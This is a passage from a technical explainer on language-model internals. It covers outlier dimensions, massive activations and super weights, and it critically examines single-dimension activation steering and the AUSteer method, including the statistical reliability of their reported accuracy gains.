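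### Three models that do not fit

OPT-13B and Gemma-2-9B have only a few outlier dimensions, and zeroing them hardly affects accuracy. When Macocco and colleagues kept only OPT-13B's four outlier dimensions, the model predicted "I" for 46,181 of the 50,000 passages. But in the full model, the four dimensions' contributions to the logit of "I" add up to almost zero, and Macocco and colleagues suggest that they may cancel out. If so, changing just one could have a larger effect than removing all four.

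StableLM-2-12B is harder to explain. Its outlier dimensions matter a lot for accuracy, but zeroing them makes the model predict fewer different tokens and raises the slope for token frequency from 1.27 to 1.72, so the outliers seem to suppress common tokens. When Macocco and colleagues kept only these dimensions, the model gave the correct token a median probability of about one in a trillion, far below the one in 100,000 expected from a uniform guess. The outliers must strongly favour wrong tokens, an effect the other dimensions normally counteract.

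Macocco and colleagues don't know why these three models differ. They also leave open whether the outliers in the other five models are part of the same mechanism as the token-frequency neurons from the previous section.

### Massive activations work through attention

Massive activations are a different kind of extreme value. They are about 1,000 times the average size, occur in at most a handful of dimensions, and appear only at certain tokens, usually the first token of a text or one with little meaning, such as a punctuation mark. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) reports that they occur only in intermediate layers. Macocco and colleagues found none in the last layers of the eight models they studied.

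Massive activations affect the output through normalisation and attention. Suppose a vector has 4,096 entries, one equal to 1,000 and the rest equal to 1. Its root mean square is about 15.7, so normalisation turns the large entry into about 64 and each of the others into about 0.06, leaving almost nothing of what distinguished this token from others.

The token therefore has nearly the same key vector in every text, which makes it a convenient default target for heads that would otherwise contribute little. Qiu and colleagues compare the result to a fixed bias in the attention softmax. Changing a massive activation could change how much many heads contribute at later positions. As with the neuron that switches off an attention head, the dimension's own column doesn't show which tokens this change would favour.

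*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) found that massive activations emerge abruptly in one layer. According to *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026), a single dimension in the input to one feed-forward network triggers them when its value is high enough or, in some models, low enough. Such a dimension could have a large effect on the output by triggering massive activations rather than through the tokens it favours.

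Qiu and colleagues show that massive activations and persistent outliers can occur separately. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS has a learned substitute for the token that attention heads attend to by default. The model has no massive activations, but some of its dimensions are still unusually large on nearly all tokens. Massive activations and persistent outliers can also occur in the same dimension. In Qwen3-235B-A22B, dimension 1423 exceeds 1,000 at the first token and is also large at most others.

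The persistent outliers that Qiu and colleagues describe probably aren't the ones that favour common words. The gains in their models can shrink such dimensions almost to zero after normalisation. Macocco and colleagues measured activations after the final gains, so a dimension suppressed this way would be unlikely to count as an outlier.

### Single weights that change the odds of "the"

One weight can also have a large effect on common words, but in the opposite direction. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found individual weights, which they call super weights, whose removal makes a model almost useless. The one in Llama-7B is an entry of the matrix D in layer 2 and sets how much neuron 7003 adds to residual dimension 3968. LLaMA2-7B and its chat version both have one in layer 1, connecting neuron 7890 to dimension 2533.

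A super weight produces a massive activation by multiplying an unusually large neuron value. When Yu and colleagues set the super weight in Llama-7B to zero, the massive activation shrank by 75%. The model's average accuracy on seven tasks fell from 70.1% to 35.1%, and its perplexity on WikiText-2 rose from 5.7 to 1,211. Zeroing 7,000 other large weights instead reduced accuracy only to 69.2%.

Across 500 prompts, removing the super weight roughly doubled the next-token probability of "the", and raised that of the full stop about fivefold and that of the comma about tenfold. For the prompt "Summer is hot. Winter is", the original model gave "cold" a probability of 81.4%. Without the super weight, the most likely token was "the", at 9.0%.

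Yu and colleagues conclude that super weights suppress stopwords. Another explanation is that removing the weight damages the model's ability to use context, so it predicts words that are common in any context. The model's top prediction after the removal has a probability of only 9.0%, which fits this explanation. Pythia-12B also overused common words at step 500, before it had learned to use context well.

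The paper attributes the suppression of stopwords to the massive activation. But restoring this activation with the weight still removed recovered only about 42% of the lost accuracy, so the weight must also matter in other ways. It acts on dimension 3968 at every token, not just where the activation is massive.

Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, confirmed the damage in five models by zeroing the weights that Yu and colleagues had listed. In OLMo-7B, perplexity rose from 9.6 to 42,024. In five other models, they zeroed weights chosen by size alone and found no measurable effect, so a large weight is not necessarily important. They measured perplexity and accuracy, not the probabilities of stopwords.

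In *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022) disabled two outlier dimensions in every layer of BERT, an older model that fills in missing words using the text on both sides. Its accuracy on a test of whether one sentence follows from another fell from 84.5% to 58.4%, while disabling two random dimensions had no effect. Macocco and colleagues point out that BERT tended to predict frequent tokens more often after this change, whereas removing last-layer outliers made most of their own models predict them less often.

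In BERT, the activations of these outlier dimensions correlate with the frequency of the input tokens and with how much attention those tokens receive. Puccetti and colleagues also trained smaller BERT models from scratch. In a model trained on ordinary text, disabling a single outlier dimension reduced accuracy by up to 12.7 percentage points. When they replaced many common tokens in the training text with rare ones, the largest drop was 2.4 points. Uneven word frequencies therefore seem to contribute to the outliers, although the altered text also produced a weaker model, which may explain part of the difference.

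Much of the conflict may come from differences in where researchers intervene. Zeroing last-layer activations removes a direct push towards common words and leaves the computation in earlier layers intact. Zeroing a weight in layer 2, or a dimension in every layer, disrupts the processing of context and may leave the push towards common words unopposed. One could test this by zeroing the super weight and the last-layer outliers together. If the explanation is right, stopwords should gain less probability than when only the super weight is zeroed. The explanation wouldn't cover StableLM-2-12B, where zeroing only last-layer dimensions favoured common tokens.

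### The outliers as one direction

Macocco and colleagues zeroed or kept all of a model's outlier dimensions together, so their experiments identify the token set of the group. If the activations were exactly constant, the group would add the same amount to token t's logit every time:

bₜ = Σ(i in O) cᵢ U[t,i]

Many sets of columns could produce the same total. One dimension might favour "the" and another "a", or each might favour a mixture of unrelated tokens whose contributions mostly cancel in the sum. In effect, the 36 dimensions in Pythia-12B push along one fixed direction in the residual stream. Training concentrates that direction in a few axes, probably because of the optimiser and the gains discussed earlier.

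A preference for common words isn't limited to outlier dimensions either. Macocco and colleagues found many ordinary dimensions whose unembedding columns also correlate strongly with token frequency, but they didn't test the effect of zeroing them. The GPT-2 bias that Kobayashi and colleagues studied is also a direction. In the smallest version, multiplying it by the tokens' embeddings gives scores whose rank correlation with word frequency is 0.78. *Your UnEmbedding Matrix is Secretly a Feature Lens for Text Embeddings* (2026) splits the unembedding matrices of Qwen, Llama and Mistral models into singular directions. The directions that the matrix amplifies most and least are most closely tied to common tokens, and they needn't line up with single dimensions.

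The results therefore support a narrower claim than Feng and colleagues make. A few dozen unusually large dimensions can jointly favour a recognisable set of tokens, but this doesn't show that each of the other 5,084 dimensions in Pythia-12B has a set of its own. The outliers could also mislead someone who steers each dimension in turn. Strengthening an outlier might lower a model's score by making "the" more likely, even if that dimension has nothing to do with the task.

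## Steering one dimension at a time inside a block

Most of the evidence for recognisable token sets comes from neurons and outlier dimensions, but Feng and colleagues make their claim about the dimensions of attention heads and feed-forward outputs. To test it, they steered single dimensions of both kinds in LLaMA2-7B-Chat and recorded how the model's accuracy on yes-or-no questions changed. They then looked at which tokens a few of these dimensions made more likely, and how extremely strong steering affected the output.

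### Accuracy across one attention head

Feng and colleagues used 3,270 questions from BoolQ, a dataset of naturally occurring yes/no questions. They counted a response as correct only if it matched the right answer exactly. Without steering, the model scored 70.52%.

They used two existing block-level methods to find heads and feed-forward networks worth steering. Both methods compare the model's activations on pairs of examples, here a question followed by its correct answer and the same question followed by the wrong one. Inference-time intervention (ITI) picks important heads and adds a fixed vector to each. The other method, SADI, was introduced by Wang, Yang and Peng (2024) in *Semantics-Adaptive Activation Intervention for LLMs via Dynamic Steering Vectors*. It instead scales the existing activations, so the change differs from one text to the next.

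The main example is head 7 in layer 27. Feng and colleagues steered every fourth of its 128 dimensions, one at a time, for a total of 32 tests. The counts in the last column of the table are calculated from their percentages.

| What they steered in the head | Accuracy | Correct answers out of 3,270 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70.52% | 2,306 |
| All 128 dimensions, with ITI | 71.56% | 2,340 |
| All 128 dimensions, with SADI | 73.70% | 2,410 |
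| Dimension 84 only | 74.53% | 2,437 |

Some of the other dimensions also raised accuracy, some lowered it, and some made little difference. The token explanation is supposed to account for these differences.

ITI and SADI normally steer between 2 and 64 heads, so restricting them to one head puts them at a disadvantage. Their full versions score 74.10% and 74.35% on the same BoolQ questions, still slightly below dimension 84. Contrastive activation addition scores higher than dimension 84, at 74.98%, but it adds a vector to all 4,096 residual dimensions, while steering dimension 84 changes only one dimension.

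### Combining dimensions, and the other blocks

Feng and colleagues next steered several dimensions together. In head 7, dimensions 28, 40, 84 and 92 had each raised accuracy, and steering all four gave a higher score than steering dimension 84 alone. Adding dimensions 108 and 116, which had each lowered accuracy, reduced the score.

They repeated the experiment in four other blocks and found that the effects varied from dimension to dimension in each. In the feed-forward output of layer 20, they sampled every hundredth of the 4,096 entries, 41 in all.

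| Block | Helpful dimensions | Harmful dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 15, head 26 | 32, 36, 48, 64 | 44, 88 |
| Layer 17, feed-forward output | 400, 800, 2400 | 2200, 3500 |
| Layer 19, head 1 | 28, 40, 100 | 64, 68 |
| Layer 20, feed-forward output | 0, 1300, 2300, 3000 | 1200, 1700 |
| Layer 27, head 7 | 28, 40, 84, 92 | 108, 116 |

Dimensions 28 and 40 help in two different heads, probably by coincidence. Each head has its own output matrix, so dimension 28 in layer 19 and dimension 28 in layer 27 have unrelated output vectors. By contrast, entry 400 of a feed-forward output adds to residual dimension 400 in every layer.

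The combinations add limited evidence, because their dimensions were chosen based on the single-dimension results. If four changes each raise accuracy, making all four at once should usually raise it further, unless they interfere with one another. The lack of serious interference is consistent with the column formula, but also with many other explanations, including one in which all four dimensions act through the same later neuron.

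A dimension can be called "helpful" or "harmful" only for a given direction of change. If slightly raising dimension 108 turns correct answers into wrong ones, slightly lowering it might turn wrong answers into correct ones.

The sample is also small and selective. If Feng and colleagues used the same spacing in all five blocks, as the positions in the table suggest, they tested 178 dimensions. They chose these from blocks that ITI and SADI had identified as important for the task, so a typical head might contain fewer dimensions that affect the answers.

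### Whether the gains could be chance

A model that always picks its most likely token will give the same 2,437 correct answers every time one steers dimension 84 in the same way. What remains uncertain is whether the gain would carry over to other questions like these. For an accuracy of 70.52% on 3,270 questions, the standard error is

√(0.7052 × 0.2948 / 3270) ≈ 0.008

or about 0.8 percentage points.

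This figure applies to each accuracy taken alone. The steered and unsteered models answered the same questions, so the gain depends only on the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. If steering corrects c answers and makes s correct answers wrong, the gain is (c − s)/3270, and its standard error is roughly √(c + s)/3270. For dimension 84, c − s is 131. Feng and colleagues don't give c and s separately, but the gain is several times its standard error across a wide range of possible values. If 231 answers changed between right and wrong, the standard error is about 0.5 points, and the gain of 4.0 points is more than eight times as large. If 1,000 changed, the standard error is about 1 point, and the gain is four times as large.

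Choosing dimension 84 from 32 candidates makes its gain look larger than it would be on new questions. If none of the 32 dimensions had any effect, the highest of their scores would still average about 2.1 standard errors above the unsteered score, assuming the scores are independent and normally distributed. This would be a spurious gain of 1 to 2 points. If the researchers also tried ten strengths for every dimension, this gain would rise to about 2.9 standard errors, or 1.3 to 2.8 points. Selection could therefore account for part of the 4.0-point gain, but probably not all of it.

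The comparison with SADI is much less secure. Dimension 84 beat whole-head SADI by 27 questions, or 0.8 points. If exactly one of the two was correct on 200 questions, the standard error of that lead would be 14 questions. Choosing the best of 32 would by itself produce a lead of about two standard errors. The data support the claim that steering one dimension can raise accuracy, but they give little reason to think that dimension 84 would also beat SADI on new questions.

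Feng and colleagues probably used the same questions to choose the helpful dimensions and to score the results. They evaluate on the full set of 3,270 questions and describe no separate set for choosing the dimensions. For their later experiments, they offer a search on 50 to 100 validation examples as a less computationally demanding alternative to their usual search over settings, which suggests that the usual search used the test questions. They describe such a search as the standard approach in earlier work on steering, and they ran the same search for the baselines in their main experiments, so SADI's scores may also benefit from selection.

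A simple remedy would be to choose the dimension on half of the questions and score it on the other half. The standard error of an accuracy would rise only to about 1.1 points, so a true gain of 4 points should still be detectable.

A fair comparison between one dimension and a whole head also depends on the strength of each intervention. If the head's 128 activations are equally large and their output vectors are perpendicular and equally long, doubling all the activations moves the residual stream √128, or about 11, times as far as doubling one. A single dimension would therefore need about 11 times the strength to have an equally large effect on the residual stream. For a feed-forward output with 4,096 entries, the factor would be 64. Feng and colleagues don't state which strengths they used in the sweep, so some of the difference between dimension 84 and the whole head may come from how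 well they tuned each strength.

### The tokens behind dimensions 44, 84 and 100

To connect the accuracies with tokens, Feng and colleagues took one BoolQ question with the answer "yes", steered three dimensions of head 7 in turn, and listed the model's five most likely next tokens after each change. Dimension 84 made "yes" more likely and "no" less likely. Dimensions 44 and 100, which had also lowered accuracy in the sweep, raised the probability of tokens that were wrong or unrelated to the question.

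This comparison has an advantage over reading the output vectors through the unembedding matrix because the researchers ran the whole model, so the lists include the effects of the later layers. Only four or five complete layers follow layer 27, depending on whether the numbering starts at 0 or 1, so fewer layers can change the effect than after layer 15.

But the lists cover only three dimensions and one question. Dimension 84 might favour "yes" after this question and have a different effect after another, because which tokens gain probability depends on the prompt. A dimension that always favours "yes" would also look helpful on this question, as it would on any question whose answer is "yes".

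A broader test would use all 32 dimensions. For each one, the difference between the "yes" and "no" entries in its token list gives its direct push towards "yes", and its average activation shows which way scaling it pushes the model. If the token explanation is right, these pushes should predict which dimensions raise or lower accuracy. Dimensions that promote unrelated words should lower accuracy only when those words become likely enough to displace "yes" and "no". The weights of LLaMA2-7B-Chat are public, so the test requires little more than a matrix multiplication and the sweep's results. Feng and colleagues report the match for dimensions 44, 84 and 100 only.

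### Better answers, or more "yes" answers

A dimension that favours "yes" could raise accuracy on BoolQ without helping the model understand any question. About 62% of BoolQ's answers are "yes" (roughly 2,030 of 3,270), so a program that always answers "yes" would score about 62%. If the unsteered model answers "no" too often, a push towards "yes" can correct more answers than it spoils.

Suppose steering dimension 84 changed 231 answers from "no" to "yes", and "yes" was right for 181 of them. The model would gain 181 correct answers and lose 50, for a net gain of 131, equal to the gain in the sweep. Its accuracy would rise by about 9 points on questions with the answer "yes" and fall by 4 on the others.

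A push can raise accuracy even on questions the model has no information about. If the push changes the answers to a random set of these questions from "no" to "yes", 62% of the new answers will be right, compared with 38% before. Changing about 550 answers this way would be enough to gain 131 correct answers.

This possibility fits the token explanation, since it assumes that dimension 84 favours "yes", but it undermines the idea that the dimension carries something useful for answering questions. If it is correct, the same steering would lower accuracy on a set where most answers were "no", or in a model that already said "yes" too often. Adding a constant to the logit of "yes" would also give the same benefit without changing the head.

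How the sweep changes an activation matters here. Feng and colleagues don't give the formula they used for it, but they follow SADI's set-up, and the method they later propose multiplies activations. If the sweep also multiplies, its effect on a question depends on the sign of the activation x₈₄. Suppose that each unit of x₈₄ adds 0.2 to the gap between the logits of "yes" and "no", and that steering adds ten times the original activation:

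| Activation before steering | Question with answer "yes" | Question with answer "no" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 on both questions | Push of 1 towards "yes" | Push of 1 towards "yes" |
| 0.5 on the first, −0.5 on the second | Push of 1 towards "yes" | Push of 1 towards "no" |

In the first row, steering only makes the model say "yes" more often. In the second row, the activation already contains evidence about the correct answer, and steering gives that evidence more weight, which would raise accuracy on both kinds of question. A real dimension could lie between these cases if its activation is positive on every question but larger when "yes" is correct.

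The example from Feng and colleagues can't distinguish these cases because its correct answer is "yes". In the second row's case, listing the top tokens for a question with the answer "no" would show dimension 84 raising "no". The dimension would then favour opposite tokens on different questions even though its output vector stayed the same, so "its token distribution" wouldn't fully describe what scaling it does.

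The scoring method allows another explanation. Exact matching counts a response as wrong if the model starts with something other than the expected answer, even if it goes on to answer correctly. Some of the 964 unsteered errors could be of this kind. A dimension that made both "yes" and "no" more likely than other openings would then raise the score by improving the format, and one that favours an unrelated word could lower it without changing the model's preference between "yes" and "no".

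A few further numbers from the same runs would separate these explanations.

| How steering could raise the score | "Yes" questions | "No" questions | Responses in the wrong format |
|---|---|---|---|
| It corrects a bias against "yes" | Accuracy rises | Accuracy falls | No change |
| It amplifies evidence in the activation | Accuracy rises | Accuracy rises | No change |
| It makes the model answer in the right format | Accuracy can rise | Accuracy can rise | Fewer |

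Feng and colleagues report only overall accuracy, so one or more of these explanations could be true. The simplest is a bias correction, since dimension 84 promotes "yes" in the published example and most of the answers are "yes". Adding a constant to the "yes" logit, tuned on the same questions, would be a natural baseline for steering any single dimension.

### Very strong steering

Feng and colleagues used KL divergence to test whether stronger steering along a dimension brings the output closer to a distribution specific to that dimension. For dimensions 84 and 44, they increased the strength from 10 to 100,000 and compared the next-token distribution at each strength with the same dimension's distribution at 100,000. This divergence fell for both dimensions as the strength increased, while the divergence between the two dimensions' outputs at the same strength rose. They conclude that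 each dimension draws the output towards its own token distribution, and that these two dimensions have different ones.

Any two directions whose output vectors give different logits should produce both results. Feng and colleagues don't derive this, but it follows from the structure of LLaMA2-7B described earlier. Suppose steering adds αv to the residual vector h at the position where the model predicts the next token. Here v is any fixed nonzero vector, and α is positive and grows without limit.

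Each later layer receives a normalised copy of the residual vector. Dividing by the root mean square limits this copy's length to √4096, or 64, however large α becomes. The gains then multiply its entries by fixed factors, so the length remains bounded.

This limits what the layers can add. An attention head's weighted average can't be longer than its longest value vector, and each value vector is a fixed matrix times an input of limited length. A feed-forward network is a continuous function, so inputs of limited length produce outputs of limited length. Together, the later layers therefore add a vector R(α) whose length never exceeds some number B, whatever the strength or the prompt.

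The final residual vector is

h + αv + R(α) = α (v + (h + R(α))/α)

The final normalisation removes the factor α, because multiplying a vector by a positive number doesn't change its normalised form. Inside the brackets, h is fixed for a given prompt and R(α) has limited length, so their sum divided by α shrinks to zero. Only v remains, and the logit of token t approaches

Σⱼ U[t,j] gⱼ vⱼ / rms(v)

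where U is the unembedding matrix and g contains the final gains. This is the score that the logit lens gives token t for the vector v, with the gains included and v's own root mean square as the scale. The prompt and the later layers have both dropped out of the formula.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues also derive a limit for strong steering in transformers. In their simplified model, a few tokens end up with all the probability because nothing normalises the final vector. LLaMA2-7B does normalise it, so the limiting logits are finite and every token keeps some probability. When steering a single feed-forward output entry i, v is a single axis with root mean square 1/64, so the limiting logit for token t is 64 gᵢ U[t,i]. If two tokens' values of gᵢ U[t,i] differ by 0.05, their limiting logits differ by 3.2, and one token is about 25 times as likely as the other.

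The four-token example from earlier shows how quickly convergence can happen. The residual vector has only two dimensions, A with the column (2, −1, 0, 0) and B with (0, 0, 2, −1), and the example now includes the final normalisation, with gains of 1. The prompt produces the vector (0, 1), so "the" is initially the most likely token. The table shows the effect of steering along A.

| Strength | yes | no | the | blue | KL divergence to the limit |
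|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.052 | 0.052 | 0.883 | 0.013 | 2.41 |
| 1 | 0.476 | 0.024 | 0.476 | 0.024 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 0.872 | 0.013 | 0.069 | 0.045 | 0.003 |
| 100 | 0.882 | 0.013 | 0.054 | 0.051 | 0.00003 |
| Limit | 0.883 | 0.013 | 0.052 | 0.052 | 0 |

The divergence falls about a hundredfold as the steering strength α rises from 10 to 100. This is because the remaining difference in the logits shrinks in proportion to 1/α at high strengths, and KL divergence is roughly proportional to the square of that difference when it is small.

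Steering along the diagonal between A and B also makes the output converge, even though this direction mixes two dimensions that favour different words. In the limit, "yes" and "the" each have a probability of 0.476. The divergence from the diagonal's output to A's is 0 before steering, 0.22 at a strength of 1 and 0.76 in the limit. A random direction and a single dimension would therefore produce the same general pattern as dimensions 44 and 84.

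The experiment's design also guarantees part of its result, because divergence is measured from the output at a strength of 100,000 and so is zero at that strength by definition. A more demanding test would compare the steered model's output with the limiting distribution calculated from the weights alone, using the formula above. Agreement would confirm that the output converges to the distribution given by the output vector, but not that single dimensions are special. To show that they are special, one would have to find a property of their limiting distributions that those of random directions lack, such as a more recognisable set of favoured tokens.

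If steering multiplies the activation, each dimension has two limits. A positive activation leads to the logits for v, and a negative one leads to the logits for −v, where the tokens at the bottom of the list become the most likely. In these limits, the prompt affects the output only through the activation's sign.

The limit also does little to explain why moderate steering changes accuracy. In Feng and colleagues' main experiments on BoolQ, strengths of 10 to 50 worked best. At these strengths, h and R(α) may still be large compared with αv, so the prompt matters and the later layers can strengthen or reverse the direct effect. The agreement at a strength of 100,000 would be just as good even if a dimension's effect at 10 came mostly through the later layers.

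Very strong steering would destroy the gain if it pushed the same way on every question, because the model would begin every response with the same token. Even if that token were "yes", accuracy could be no higher than about 62%, well below the unsteered 70.52%. If dimension 84 works like this, accuracy must rise with steering strength at first and later fall. Taimeskhanov and colleagues describe a similar "sweet spot" in their simplified model, where the probabilities of unrelated tokens peak at lower strengths than those of the target tokens. In that model, the best strength also varies with the prompt, so using a single strength for all 3,270 questions would be a compromise.

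With multiplication, by contrast, accuracy under extreme steering would show whether the activation contains evidence about the answer. If "yes" is the top token for v and "no" is the top token for −v, the model would answer "yes" whenever x₈₄ was positive and "no" whenever it was negative. Its first-token accuracy would then equal the accuracy of predicting the answer from the sign of x₈₄. A score near 62%, with nearly every answer "yes", would suggest that the dimension pushes toward "yes" regardless of the question. A clearly higher score would mean that dimension 84 distinguishes questions whose answer is "yes" from those whose answer is "no".

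## Choosing a few dimensions to steer

If the dimensions of a block have different effects, steering a few well-chosen ones should work better than steering all of them. Feng and colleagues based a method called AUSteer on this idea. It uses a score calculated from examples to rank all the dimensions in a model's attention heads or feed-forward outputs, and changes at most 100 of them. Unlike their single-dimension sweep, AUSteer doesn't have to try each dimension in turn.

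### How AUSteer picks and changes dimensions

AUSteer uses the same kind of contrastive pairs as ITI and SADI, such as a question with its correct answer and with a wrong one, and up to 1,000 of them for each task. For each dimension i and pair j, the method calculates the difference between the two activations:

mᵢⱼ = xᵢ(correct) − xᵢ(wrong)

Feng and colleagues call this difference the activation momentum and keep only its sign. They score each dimension by the larger of r⁺, the share of pairs in which the difference is positive, and r⁻, the share in which it is negative. AUSteer selects the k dimensions with the highest scores.

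SADI, the earlier method that AUSteer builds on, ranks dimensions by the mean difference instead. Activations tend to grow with depth, so a ranking by size can favour later layers, while a count of signs puts all layers on the same scale. This example has three dimensions and five pairs:

| Dimension | Differences in the five pairs | r⁺ | r⁻ | Score | Mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4, 0.5, −0.2, 0.8, 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.42 |
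| 2 | −0.1, −0.3, −0.2, −0.1, −0.3 | 0 | 1 | 1.0 | −0.20 |
| 3 | 9.0, −0.1, −0.2, 0.1, −0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.70 |

If k is 2, AUSteer picks dimensions 2 and 1. A ranking by mean difference would put dimension 3 first because of a single extreme pair.

When the model answers a new question, AUSteer replaces each selected activation with

xᵢ + γᵢxᵢ

where γᵢ is αr⁺ if r⁺ is larger than r⁻, and −αr⁻ otherwise. The strength α is the same for all dimensions. If α is 10, an activation of 0.5 in dimension 1 becomes 0.5 + 8 × 0.5 = 4.5, and an activation of 0.5 in dimension 2 becomes 0.5 − 10 × 0.5 = −4.5.

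This update reverses the sign of dimensions like the second one, although Feng and colleagues write that it preserves the activation's sign. The best strengths in their experiments ranged from 8 to 100, and r⁻ is at least 0.5 for any dimension with a negative γ, so each such dimension changes sign and becomes at least three times as large.

The update also moves an activation towards its usual value for correct answers only when the activation is positive. If dimension 1 starts at −0.5, AUSteer changes it to −4.5, although this dimension is usually higher when the answer is correct.

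A dimension can also score high without carrying any information about whether an answer is correct. If AUSteer reads activations at the last token of each text, as SADI does, a dimension that is higher after "yes" than after "no" would score about 0.62 on BoolQ, because about 62% of BoolQ's answers are "yes". With 1,000 pairs and the 131,072 feed-forward output dimensions of LLaMA2-7B, the highest score would be only about 0.57 if every difference were a coin toss and the dimensions were independent.

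### Results with at most 100 dimensions

The table shows average accuracy on five tasks: BoolQ; COPA, which asks for the more plausible cause or effect of an event; WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reasoning; and two sets of arithmetic word problems, SVAMP and MAWPS. STA picks features of a sparse autoencoder and adds a vector to the whole residual stream.

| Method | Dimensions changed | LLaMA2-7B-Chat | Gemma2-9B | Qwen3-8B |
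|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0 | 56.01 | 78.21 | 78.64 |
| ITI | 2 to 64 whole heads | 58.97 | 81.17 | 80.16 |
| Contrastive activation addition | 3,584 or 4,096 | 58.47 | 81.11 | 80.63 |
| SADI | 2 to 64 whole heads | 59.49 | 82.05 | 80.80 |
| STA | 3,584 | – | 81.86 | – |
| AUSteer, head dimensions | Up to 100 | 59.64 | 82.83 | 83.21 |
| AUSteer, feed-forward outputs | Up to 100 | 61.34 | 83.96 | 81.50 |

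One version of AUSteer has the highest average in each model. On Gemma2-9B, more than half of its 1.91-point lead over SADI comes from COPA, where it scores 97.6% and SADI scores 92.4%, a difference of 26 questions out of 500. The two methods made 50 errors in total, so they differed on at most 50 questions, and the standard error of the lead is at most about 7 questions. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain the COPA result. The leads on the other four tasks range from 0.5 to 2 points.

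AUSteer's best version on Gemma2-9B changes feed-forward outputs, while this version of SADI changes attention heads. AUSteer's lead may come partly from steering a better component. When both methods steer attention heads, AUSteer leads by 0.15 points on LLaMA2-7B-Chat, 0.78 on Gemma2-9B and 2.41 on Qwen3-8B.

The comparison also omits two other versions of SADI. *Semantics-Adaptive Activation Intervention for LLMs via Dynamic Steering Vectors* had already tested the scaling of selected single neurons and single hidden-state dimensions. On the three tasks that both papers used with LLaMA2-7B-Chat, the results were:

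| Method | What it scales | COPA | BoolQ | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SADI | Whole heads | 78.80 | 74.35 | 53.04 |
| SADI | Single neurons | 82.20 | 70.40 | 51.93 |
| SADI | Single hidden-state dimensions | 81.00 | 76.25 | 52.64 |
| AUSteer | Single head dimensions | 75.40 | 76.27 | 52.80 |
| AUSteer | Single feed-forward output dimensions | 82.80 | 75.57 | 53.28 |

AUSteer's best score beats SADI's best by three questions on COPA and by one on BoolQ. But finer steering isn't reliably better, even when the method is otherwise the same. Across the seven multiple-choice tasks in the SADI paper, steering whole heads averaged 70.08%, compared with 67.24% for single neurons and 66.14% for hidden-state dimensions. On StoryCloze, where the model picks the right ending for a story, scaling hidden-state dimensions reduced accuracy from 65.06% to 55.99%.

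AUSteer's best settings also depend heavily on the task. The best number of dimensions, k, ranged from 2 to 100, and the main results come from searching over both k and α on the test questions. Feng and colleagues repeated the search on LLaMA2-7B-Chat with 100 validation examples per task, and AUSteer's average fell from 61.34% to 61.03%. SADI averaged 59.49% with the full search, so tuning on the test questions seems to explain little of AUSteer's lead.

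AUSteer's results on text generation are good but less uniform. Its best detoxification score on LLaMA2-7B-Chat was 89.66, compared with 86.32 for SADI, but on Gemma2-9B it was 99.25, slightly below STA's 99.33. AUSteer also improved multiple-choice accuracy in models as large as Llama-3.3-70B, though for that model it was compared only with the unsteered version. The 70B model's accuracy on COPA rose from 98.6% to 99.2%, a gain of three questions.

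### How much depends on the choice

Feng and colleagues tested which parts of AUSteer matter by replacing them one at a time in the version that steers Gemma2-9B's feed-forward outputs.

| Version | Five-task average |
|---|---|
| No steering | 78.21 |
| Random dimensions | 79.08 |
| Dimensions with the largest activation differences | 83.12 |
| Adding the mean difference instead of scaling | 82.05 |
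| The same strength for every dimension | 83.04 |
| Full AUSteer | 83.96 |

Steering randomly chosen dimensions gained only 0.87 points, compared with 5.75 for AUSteer, so the choice of dimensions clearly matters. But SADI's older selection rule gained 4.91 points, or 85% as much as AUSteer. AUSteer's method of counting signs therefore added 0.84 points, while the standard error of a single five-task average is about 0.7 points, mostly because SVAMP has only 300 test problems. Comparing the two rules on the same questions may be more precise, but the benefit of counting signs is much less certain than the benefit of using some score to choose dimensions.

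Choosing well seems to matter less for whole heads on some tasks. In the SADI paper, steering random heads gave nearly half of the method's gain on StoryCloze and about 90% of its much smaller gain on WinoGrande.

Adding the mean difference always pushes an activation towards its value for correct answers. Scaling pushes the opposite way whenever the activation is negative, yet it scored 1.91 points higher. AUSteer may therefore work by amplifying evidence already present in the activation, rather than by making activations resemble those for correct answers.

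Feng and colleagues also found that tasks shared very few of the selected dimensions in Gemma2-9B. They concluded that the dimensions are highly specialised, but this conclusion calls for some caution. The model has 42 layers with 3,584 feed-forward outputs each, or 150,528 in total, so two random sets of 100 would share fewer than 0.1 dimensions on average. Even a few shared dimensions would therefore be far more than chance predicts. If thousands of dimensions have similar scores, small differences between the examples could also decide which ones reach the top 100.

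Similarly, ranking autoencoder features can separate good candidates from poor ones without finding the best combination. In *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, Liu, Wang and Zou (2026) kept the 50 highest-ranked features and drew another 50 at random from roughly the next 100. Some of the 32 resulting sets steered Gemma2-2B better than the original top 100. The researchers attribute this to autoencoders splitting one concept into several similar features, only some of which receive high scores.

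### What happens when AUSteer steers more dimensions

The most direct evidence for steering fewer dimensions comes from COPA. Feng and colleagues applied AUSteer to increasingly large sets in LLaMA2-7B-Chat.

| Dimensions steered | Accuracy on COPA |
|---|---|
| 0 | 70.8% |
| Under 100 | 82.8% |
| 200 | 77.2% |
| 500 | 73.2% |
| 1,000 | 70.8% |
| 3,000 | 70.6% |
| 5,000 | 70.4% |
| 10,000 | 70.4% |

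The experiment shows that steering the largest sets of dimensions loses the benefit, but not that it does harm. Feng and colleagues describe the results for these sets as worse than no steering, but the difference is 0.4 points, or two questions on a test of 500.

Their explanation is that the extra dimensions favour irrelevant or harmful tokens. But scaling 10,000 equally large activations also produces a change 10 times as long as scaling 100, so a fair comparison would hold the length of the change constant. If the search for the best setting included very weak strengths, the least harmful setting for 10,000 dimensions may have been one that left them almost unchanged.

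Changing thousands of dimensions can still help if the method sets the change to each one separately. Contrastive activation addition changes 4,096 dimensions and scores 75.2% on COPA, while AUSteer with 3,000 or 5,000 dimensions does no better than the unsteered model. AUSteer's poor result is therefore due to how it scales lower-ranked dimensions, as well as how many it scales.

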